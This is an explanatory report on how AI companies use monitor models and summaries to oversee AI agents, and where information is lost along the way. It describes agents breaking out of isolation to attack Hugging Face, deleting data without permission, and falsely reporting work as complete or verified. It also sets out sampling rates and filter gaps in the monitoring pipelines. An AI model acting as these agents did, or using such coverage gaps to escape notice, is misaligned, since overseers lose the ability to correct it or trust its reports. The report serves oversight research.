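# Information loss when AI monitors summarise agent activity for human reviewers

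## Why do people review AI agents through summaries?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, email or a web browser. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) distinguishes agents, which turn a broad goal into a plan and act on it in live software, from chatbots, which mainly answer users' questions. The model writes an action, and the ordinary software around it carries out the action and returns the result so that the model can write the next one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this software the harness. If someone asks an agent to repair a failing program, for example, the model may begin with a command that runs the program's tests. The harness runs them and returns an error message, the model writes a change to the code, and the loop continues for dozens or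 thousands of steps, often with nobody watching.

The stored record of one such run is the transcript, which many papers call a trajectory. It holds the user's instructions, the model's messages, every tool call and every result. Often it also includes the model's chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts. Engineers measure length in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Transcripts vary widely in length. In one collection used to test monitoring methods in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), the median transcript has about 4,500 tokens, or a few pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent carried out a machine-learning research project and wrote a paper about it.

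People need to know what is in these records because agents make mistakes, sometimes exceed their instructions, and now take actions that have direct effects. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for editing files, running code or making payments grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

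Checking only the finished product is not enough. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a final score does not show the strategies an agent tried and dropped, its recoveries from error or any attempt to cheat. Their research agent delivered a complete manuscript, but only the record of the run showed that it had spent its effort on operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses.

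### The oversight chain

Developers therefore place another AI model, called a monitor, between the agent and the person to read the agent's activity and report on it. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one frontier agent (one built on a most advanced model) to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests such models. A monitor that works in real time can block an action, while one that works afterwards can only raise a flag, a mark or score that draws human attention to a transcript. A reviewer then reads what the monitor has produced and decides what to do. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists both automated safeguards and human review as ways monitoring can prevent harm.

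The reviewer in this chain trusts the monitor more than the agent. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a paper on checking agents' records against company rules, traces trusted monitoring to the field of AI control and to work by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024. AI control studies how people can safely get useful work out of a model that might be trying to deceive them. In the strict form of trusted monitoring, developers have good grounds to believe that the trusted model is not scheming, commonly because it is too weak to scheme well, while the untrusted agent is more capable. When one frontier agent monitors another, the developer can no longer rely on the monitor being weak and needs a different reason to trust it.

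AI research is a natural setting for reviewing agents through summaries. A laboratory might leave several hundred agents running experiments overnight, have a trusted model read each run, and have a researcher use that model's reports in the morning to decide which experiments to stop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes an optimistic case for this kind of oversight. Automating routine work could give researchers more time for oversight. Agents also leave far more extensive logs than human researchers do, and a laboratory can watch them continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with human staff. However, the logs are only useful if a person or a model reads them.

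### The reading load

As an illustration with invented but moderate figures, suppose that a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and that each transcript has 30,000 tokens. That makes 300 million tokens a day, or about 225 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a pause covers 120,000 words, so reading everything would take 225,000,000 ÷ 120,000 = 1,875 people every day. This is an underestimate, since much of a transcript is code and program output, which people read more slowly than prose.

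A single long run can be too much for one person to read. At the same pace, the 13 million tokens of the research run that Pilditch and colleagues studied would take one reader about 81 working days. The main agent handed out work 79 times to sub-agents, which are helper agents it started for particular jobs. The sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who followed only the main agent would have missed most of the activity. Evaluators can't simply hire more readers, because the work needs specialists who can connect events far apart in a transcript. These specialists are scarce, and their available time does not grow with the volume of text or the pace of new models.

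In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Reading them all would have taken one person more than 8,000 working days, even if each had held only one million tokens.

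The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which searched the transcripts, picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team spot-checked what it could, but passages were hard to interpret out of context, so it had to defer to its AI analysts to a substantial extent. It could not fully trust them, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered some of the attacking agents, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Still, the investigators judged that without AI help a comparable inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

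### Four ways to condense a transcript

A hypothetical run illustrates what condensing does. A company tells an agent to free space on a server by deleting only temporary files, and to ask before touching anything else. The agent deletes the temporary files, but this frees too little space, so it deletes three backup folders without asking. Forty steps later, another program fails because a folder is missing, and the agent tries to restore what it deleted. It recovers two of the folders, but the third is lost. The agent's closing message reports a successful clean-up.

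The shortest account of this run would be a score or a flag, which records how suspicious the run seemed but not what happened in it. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, the monitor reads the user's requests, the tool calls and their outputs, writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 1 to 10. This scale worked significantly better than a yes or no when the researchers could tolerate few false alarms. However, they entered a 5 whenever the monitor refused the task or gave no usable score, so someone who sees only a 5 can't tell whether the monitor was moderately suspicious or made no assessment.

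Selected excerpts keep the exact wording of a few moments and omit everything between them. For the server run, a monitor might copy the three deletion commands. The reviewer would have firm evidence of what the agent deleted, but would not know that the deletions were forbidden unless the monitor had also copied the instruction. The METR team had this problem with its passages from the Hugging Face transcripts.

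A free-text summary retells what happened in new words, or only the events that the summariser (the monitor, or the part of it that writes the summary) treated as important. It is the easiest form to read, and Anthropic uses it. People there get through roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

A structured record has fixed fields for the same kinds of fact in every run, such as each action, its target and its outcome. One version is the ledger in *Write Once, Check Many*. A model writes it once for each transcript, without having seen any company policy, and the company can later check it against many policies without going back to the transcript. In the server run, a ledger would have an entry for every deletion and every attempted recovery, including the one that failed. Whether the agent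 broke a rule would be decided later. Pilditch and colleagues built software that produces another version, made up of tables of events and of labels that a model has assigned to the agent's behaviour. Each entry is tied to its place in the transcript.

Suppose the monitor condenses the server run into two sentences of free text: "The agent cleared temporary files and old backups to free disk space. It later restored the backups it had removed." The order to ask first is missing, so a breach of instructions looks like routine maintenance. This is an omission, a fact in the transcript that the summary leaves out. The second sentence is a distortion, a fact that the summary mentions but gets wrong. One folder is gone for good, but the reader would think the agent had repaired its mistake. A reviewer who saw only these two sentences would have no reason to open the transcript.

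### From errors in one summary to errors across many runs

Recall is the share of real violations that a monitor, or a whole pipeline, catches. If the monitor flags the server run but the reviewer closes the case after reading the misleading summary, the violation counts towards the monitor's recall but not the pipeline's. A false alarm is a harmless transcript that the monitor flags as a violation, such as a run in which the agent deleted a backup after asking for and receiving permission.

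In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave several AI models transcripts that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a test to get a better score) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). Stricter settings meant to catch every case produced more false alarms.

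Suppose 100 of the imaginary company's 10,000 daily runs contain a real violation. At 80% recall, the monitor catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless runs, which adds 495 false alarms. About six in seven of the 575 flags are therefore false, so a flag usually needs further review. Reading all 575 transcripts in full would still take 108 people. Summaries of 200 words each would total 115,000 words, which one person can just about read in a day. This reduction in reading makes summaries hard to avoid, but the reviewer must then rely on 200 words per run to tell the 80 real violations from the 495 false alarms.

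Cybersecurity analysts already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen expect the same burden wherever automated systems flag agents' failures and people must review the flags. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the review. Hall and Thompson found the models they tested extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but did not consider them a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Some missed cases are tolerable in an estimate, but not when a laboratory is looking for one act of sabotage.

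### Why oversight depends more on such chains

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, examines how well people can oversee AI systems and how this is likely to change. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. Their definition of oversight covers auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

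Developers can justify releasing a weak AI system by arguing that it could do little harm. As systems become more capable of harm, that argument fails, and the safety case depends increasingly on evidence that someone would detect bad behaviour. The most informative evidence at present is the chain of thought, but there is too much of it for people to read. Taylor (2026), in a post presenting *Loss of Oversight*, notes that AI systems increasingly do this reading. *Loss of Oversight* therefore includes failure of the AI monitor among the ways oversight through chain of thought could fail. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of protection where a harmful act is plainly incriminating, but according to the report, this is not sufficient.

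UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* finds that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems but rely on properties that developers may not preserve. For instance, models mostly reason in readable text, but future designs might reason in internal states that no person or monitor can read directly. A summariser would then have only the agent's actions and messages to condense. The report's experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, and about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm if they did. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and concludes that the foundations of oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

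That conclusion rested largely on expert judgement and published research. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) added results from the institute's own tests of frontier models before release. It reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated in May.

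## How do AI companies condense agent activity before a person sees it?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have AI models read transcripts and pass a small part of the material on to people. Anthropic's monitors write summaries, and in some cases summaries of those summaries. OpenAI's monitors mostly select rather than summarise, so people see a few escalated cases and none of the others.

### Summaries of summaries

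In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on a website. The usual safeguard at the time was a classifier, a model that scores a single request or reply for harm. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) explains why Anthropic wanted more than a classifier.

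Some harm is visible only in aggregate. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks. The individual requests look the same, so nobody can distinguish the two using only the number a classifier gives each request. Developers train classifiers on known harms, so a new form of abuse may also pass unflagged. Staff can't read all the unflagged traffic to find it, because there is too much and reading it could intrude on users' privacy.

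Sumers and colleagues describe hierarchical summarisation, a two-stage method that works alongside the classifiers. In the first stage, a model reads one interaction, meaning everything that went into Claude and Claude's reply. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model reduces it to a few hundred tokens of text with a set structure, covering what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.

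These summaries are short enough that a model can read hundreds at once. In the second stage, a model combines them, usually all from one user, into a usage report. The report breaks down the kinds of activity, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions so that a person can look them up. For example, if each of 300 interactions has 200,000 tokens and each summary has 300, the second model reads 90,000 tokens instead of 60 million. It can reason across a user's whole activity, which a classifier of single requests cannot do, but it sees only the summaries, which are 0.15% as long as the original text.

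Anthropic gave the summariser a set of harm tiers with examples of each. The summariser assigns a tier along with its account, and staff use the tier to decide which reports to open. Anthropic also instructed the summariser to flag plainly harmful use that fits none of the descriptions. It did this when users tried to buy components and precursors for explosives, which Anthropic's specification had not explicitly covered. A summariser with open-ended instructions can therefore catch some harms that a fixed list misses. However, because the same model writes the account and assigns the tier, if it misunderstands an interaction, both are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

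### How Anthropic checked its summaries

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using both real traffic and attacks staged by the company's own testers. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it captured everything important). Counting summaries with only minor deficiencies as passes, the team found 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The summariser was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than the models companies use now.

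This test was meaningful because raters who have the original in front of them can notice omissions. But they were judging whether a summary was good enough to decide if a user was doing harm, and a different question may need different facts. In the server clean-up described earlier, the instruction to ask before deleting anything else is one clause in a long transcript. A summary that left it out could still show that the user was not abusing Claude, but it would be useless for judging whether the agent had disobeyed.

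Small error rates also add up. If the team's rates held for every user, a usage report built from 300 summaries would include about 12 that failed on accuracy and six that failed on completeness. The report would still reveal a click farm, because the same behaviour appears in hundreds of summaries, but it might miss a single harmful act.

The usage reports were harder to check because they contain broader inferences. Anthropic's reviewers read each report first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, opened the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts. The random sample is a sensible guard against a summariser that cites unrepresentative cases, but reviewers drew it only for reports that already pointed to a violation. If a report had left out evidence and made a harmful user look harmless, reviewers would have had no reason to open the prompts, and nobody would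 have recorded the error.

Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable as indicators of how people were using the feature. They also measured the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgements, using recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). Since the reviewers started from the summary, harm that was not visible in the summary would not count as a miss. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious abuse in the early months of the feature, but a monitor that overlooked serious abuse would have produced the same result.

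### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

The computer use system looked for customers who misused Claude. Anthropic now uses the same kind of summarising to check whether Claude itself misbehaves when the company's staff use it as an agent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company monitors and summarises the activity of Claude Code, its coding agent. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.5 checks at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. A fairly small minority had opted out, for example because they use Claude Code with user data that needs privacy protections the monitor can't yet provide. Each check also includes the earlier steps of the run, so the monitor reads well over 10% of all actions. It produces around 10,000 flags a week. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discards common kinds of false alarm, and a summarisation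 tool running on the same model condenses the remaining transcripts. A researcher who specialises in AI control then reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

That is one transcript for every 500 flags. The report does not explain how the researcher chooses the 20. If the summaries guide the choice, a transcript with a harmless-looking summary is unlikely to be chosen, which is the same gap as in the computer use workflow. By February, Anthropic had tested the monitor on staged misbehaviour, but not the filter that follows it or the whole pipeline.

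In an alignment risk update in April 2026, Anthropic described a larger system with two monitors. One reads only the agent's output, including its chain of thought. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the agent's instructions, earlier steps and tool results. In the server example, a monitor that reads only output would see the command that deletes the backups, but not the order to ask first unless the agent mentioned it. Anthropic limits this problem by sending everything the output monitor flags to the one that also reads the prompt, but this does not help when the output monitor would have needed the missing context to flag the activity.

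Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on the same system. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the coverage as follows.

| Activity inside Anthropic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning text, from the most common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning text and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
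| Tool calls that could have an impact, from common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

A 25% sample covers more than 25% of agent activity, because the prompt at each step contains earlier steps. If the system independently samples each of ten eligible tool calls in a run, the monitor has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, chance of checking at least one. At a rate of 0.2%, a run with 100 steps has an 18% chance of being checked at least once. A check in the middle of a run also misses what the agent does afterwards. According to the commentary, roughly half of the tokens from agent harnesses reach the monitor that reads prompts at some point.

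Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the appendix in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The monitors look for severe violations of what the user intended, deception of the user, weakened security, deliberate sabotage, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to one of eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has defined. A second stage filters out common false alarms, and a hierarchical summarisation tool brings the most concerning actions to AI control researchers. The researchers "manually review on the order of 50 trajectories per week", which confirms the commentary's figure and also appears in the April update.

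The April update also gives the other commonly cited figure, around 30 summaries a week. That figure covers flags from the monitor that reads prompts, while the 50 seems to cover both monitors, so the two are compatible. It is unclear whether reviewers read the whole transcript for each of the 50 or start from a summary and open the parts that look important. For a run of several hundred steps, the second method would involve much less scrutiny.

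### Where Anthropic's process loses cases

The April update gives an example of information lost between the first flag and the reviewer. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then in internal use, twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on its high-risk routes, which don't include accidental deletion. The company still considers the deletions clear violations of user intent and would like the pipeline to surface them.

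In these cases, the first monitor had already detected what mattered, but a later stage with narrower criteria removed it. The second stage has to filter heavily because researchers could not read all the flags otherwise. It discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. Mowshowitz reports a similar trade-off in the August figures, where the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true positives. He is more worried about losses that follow a predictable pattern than about random ones, because repeated misbehaviour would still come to light if the losses were random.

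An incident in the August report shows a different kind of loss, in which no monitoring record exists. According to the commentary, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. With the Mythos Preview deletions, by contrast, the monitor had flagged the exchanges, and a reviewer who knew to look could have gone back to them.

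Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of frontier agents. The publication followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but mostly it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has now added a classifier that can block an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, end the task and alert a person.

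Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company condensed agent activity to answer one narrow question, whether there had been further incidents. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

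This worked at a scale far beyond routine monitoring partly because the question was specific. Internet access usually leaves a recognisable trace in the text, so a crude scan can discard most transcripts without losing the relevant fact. Whoever writes a general summary has to anticipate what a later reader will want to know, whereas Anthropic knew the question before it condensed anything and still had the full transcripts to search.

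### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It received everything the agent saw and did during a run, including its tool calls and chain of thought. According to Help Net Security, the monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and review followed about 30 minutes later.

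The monitor therefore judges the run before anyone has condensed it. Most of the information is lost at the next step, when the monitor assigns a severity level and people see only the cases above a threshold. Reviewers at OpenAI get no account of a run that the monitor classifies as harmless. Anthropic's 2025 system could at least produce a usage report in which someone might notice an odd pattern. But a summary could leave out the instruction that an agent broke, so a monitor that reads the whole run is less likely to miss the breach than one that reads a summary.

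OpenAI disclosed that its system monitored tens of millions of runs in five months, IT Brief UK reports. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is reserved for rare, serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many from staff deliberately testing the system, and these went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. That is about 46 alerts a week, close to the 50 transcripts a week at Anthropic. If OpenAI's total was 20 million runs, people saw about one in 20,000.

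OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported through other channels, as well as incidents they had not reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches the kind of misbehaviour people notice while they work, but much weaker evidence about behaviour that neither employees nor the monitor would notice.

At both companies, the timing of a flag limits what reviewers can do with it. Help Net Security, reporting on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, notes that the risk score may arrive after a colleague has reviewed the agent's code or merged it into the shared codebase. The reviewer then has to decide whether to undo the agent's work, and may need to know both what the agent did and what now depends on it.

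### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a larger system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), the system now covers internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, all frontier evaluations, and all frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

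NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) describes how activity moves through OpenAI's monitoring system. Small classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity rather than its text. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, which also produces more false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to another AI model, which can correct the probes' mistakes, except any that it shares with them. Anthropic's computer use workflow had no equivalent random check, because its reviewers sampled activity only after a report had aroused suspicion.

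Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer, a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. For this traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text, as agents do on long tasks. The agent then works from its summary, and the full detail of the earlier work remains only in the stored transcript.

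If the reviewer model finds something suspicious, an investigative agent takes over. It can look up the purpose of a test, read the available transcripts from before and after the monitored agent's summaries, reconstruct the order of events and run code to examine the evidence. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents and another for alignment problems. Unlike a summariser, which condenses the text it receives, an investigator can go back for facts that turn out to matter. It would have a good chance of finding the missing permission in the server example if the reviewer model had sent it the case. The investigative agent also helps decide whether a case needs a person, so if an investigation goes wrong, a person may never see the case.

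OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew this incident well, so the replay is limited evidence about unfamiliar behaviour. Stronger evidence comes from September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

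### What the reviewer's screen shows

Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about which models read the transcripts and how many cases reach people, but neither has published what a reviewer's screen shows. For the 2025 system, Sumers and colleagues list the contents of a summary and mention its citations, but withhold the exact instructions to the summariser so that attackers can't exploit them. Anthropic's risk reports name a summarisation tool without giving an example of its output. OpenAI has described what the investigative agent can do, but not how its findings are presented to the person who responds to the alert.

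An outsider therefore can't tell whether these reviewers see the user's original instruction next to the agent's action, whether the summary quotes the transcript, or whether each statement links to its source, as in some research tools. Outsiders also can't tell whether the screen gives the monitor's reasons for a flag or marks the parts of a run that no monitor read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published an outside review of the August report's misalignment section in October 2026, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

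The missing detail makes some failures hard to interpret. In its August post, Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags about training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which is the right remedy if the reviewers had the evidence and judged it too leniently. It would help much less if what they saw had left out the evidence.

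## What do summaries leave out or distort, and why?

The two-sentence summary of the server clean-up left out the instruction to ask first and misreported the restored backups. Summaries can lose information in other ways too. The table below lists eight, with examples from an imaginary run in which an agent moves an online shop's order database to a new server overnight.

| Loss | In the transcript | In the summary |
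|---|---|---|
| A minor-looking fact dropped | The agent turned off the fraud check for a speed test and never turned it back on. | "The speed test went well." |
| Exact values dropped | 1,312 of 48,000 orders failed to copy. | "Nearly all orders copied." |
| Order and repetition flattened | The agent tried a forbidden command 14 times, then asked for permission. | "The agent asked for permission to run the command." |
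| The actor left unnamed | A sub-agent deleted the old tables. | "Clean-up removed the old tables." |
| A failed or skipped step reported as done | The agent planned to check the copied orders but never did. | "The agent copied and checked the orders." |
| Uncertainty removed | The agent wrote that a full disk might have caused a crash. | "A full disk caused the crash." |
| Urgency lowered | Anyone on the internet can read customers' addresses. | "One page's privacy settings need a review at some point." |
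| A reassurance added | A backup failed, and the transcript mentions no other copy. | "A backup failed, but an earlier copy exists." |

The first four rows are omissions and the last four are distortions, but the two categories overlap. For example, dropping the word "might" is an omission that makes a guess read as a finding.

Omissions are harder to notice than distortions. A reader who doubts a distorted sentence can compare it with the transcript, but an omitted fact leaves nothing in the summary to check, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out. AI checkers have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of medical notes that differed in one fact. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the flawed note lacked a fact, they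 did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Omissions also seem to be the more common error in AI-written medical notes and summaries. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in AI-written notes. Lin (2026), in *OmitEHR*, describes them as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. Anthropic's check of its computer use summaries found slightly fewer failures of completeness than of accuracy, but its raters only asked whether a summary was good enough to judge harm. Doctors need many more facts from a note than raters need to judge harm, so a note can be incomplete in more ways.

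### How plans and guesses turn into facts

Agents often report steps they did not complete. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights. It clicked through the website without capturing the page, said it could see the reservation details, and created two real calendar events marked as confirmed. It then told the user the booking was complete, although it had never verified the confirmation.

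Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents' reports are misleading. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file, even though the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

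These figures describe agents' own reports, not summaries by a separate monitor. A monitor has access to the tool calls, which show whether a file was opened. But the agent's closing message is already a short, fluent account of the run, and a summariser that relies on it will repeat its errors. In the server example, the agent's closing message reported a successful clean-up.

A summariser can also introduce errors. According to Fox and colleagues, two of three commercial note-writing tools recorded a physical examination, which can't happen over the phone, in their notes of telephone consultations. The tools had rewritten what the patient said as something the doctor had observed.

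Summaries can also distort more subtly, by changing how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then compared how certain the two versions sounded. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models had the problem too. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of scientific findings when rewriting them as news, a task that invites confident language, and of 27% of radiology sentences when paraphrasing them. When the five smaller models summarised whole abstracts, they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, although the researchers had not validated this measure as thoroughly.

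*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined a related distortion, in which a summary draws a broader conclusion than its source. The study compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it dropped a quantity, moved a past result into the present tense or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, a trial found that two specific weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug effective and safe for such patients.

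Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by the three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) than in the original medical abstracts, depending on the model and the prompt. The rate in summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the rate in the originals. In a separate comparison on full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts. The test is strict, since a change of tense alone can count as an overgeneralisation. Newer models have replaced all ten that were tested.

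Both studies concern ordinary documents, so their rates may not apply to agent transcripts, but the errors would still matter there. An agent looking for a fault writes down many guesses, and a reviewer needs to know which ones it confirmed. A reviewer told that "the repair works" would make a different decision from one told that "the agent tested the repair on three of 40 machines."

### Why a summariser drops side facts

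A summary has to leave out most of a transcript, so the summariser must choose which facts to keep. It tends to rank them by their relevance to the apparent main story, unless its instructions specify something else. In the imaginary database run, the main story is whether the agent moved the orders to the new server. The disabled fraud check had no effect on the move, so it ranks low, although it may be the only fact that requires someone to act.

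*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence that 13 older models have a stable ranking of information by importance. The researchers had the models summarise the same documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words, assuming that a model drops the least important facts first. In summaries of clinical trials, the topic of the study appeared even at 10 words, while the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. Three physicians rated statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, but the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5.

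Across all the documents, the models' ranking correlated only weakly with that of human experts (0.24 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The experts often disagreed with one another too, so the models had no single correct ranking to match. Even so, a reviewer can't assume that a model would leave out the same things as a specialist.

In the same study, models' direct ratings of importance only partly matched what they kept in their summaries, so asking a model what it considers important does not reliably predict what it will drop. Fox and colleagues found that when two frontier models graded the importance of the same medical details, they agreed barely more than chance would predict. Two models that graded with a written rubric agreed much more, which suggests that importance becomes clearer once someone has stated what the summary is for.

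### Rules rank below progress

The best evidence from agent transcripts comes from compaction, the step in which an agent on a long task replaces the earlier text in its working memory with its own summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

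The instruction to ask first in the server run is one of the kinds that these summaries lost most often. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops the rules because it can continue without them, though not correctly. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the pattern of losses.

When a summary drops a rule, the agent's behaviour can change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. One summary had changed the request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails.

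In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), shortening an agent's history led it to break the limits on what it could do only when the shortened version left those limits out. Agents broke the limits in none of the runs with the full history or with a shortened history that kept the limits, but in 87% of the runs with a shortened history that omitted them.

Limited space still causes some omissions. Wang and colleagues varied the text from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. On transcripts of tool-using agents, the summaries kept around 90% of users' standing instructions at the shortest length and fewer as the text grew. More facts had to fit into the same few sentences, so the ranking matters more on long runs.

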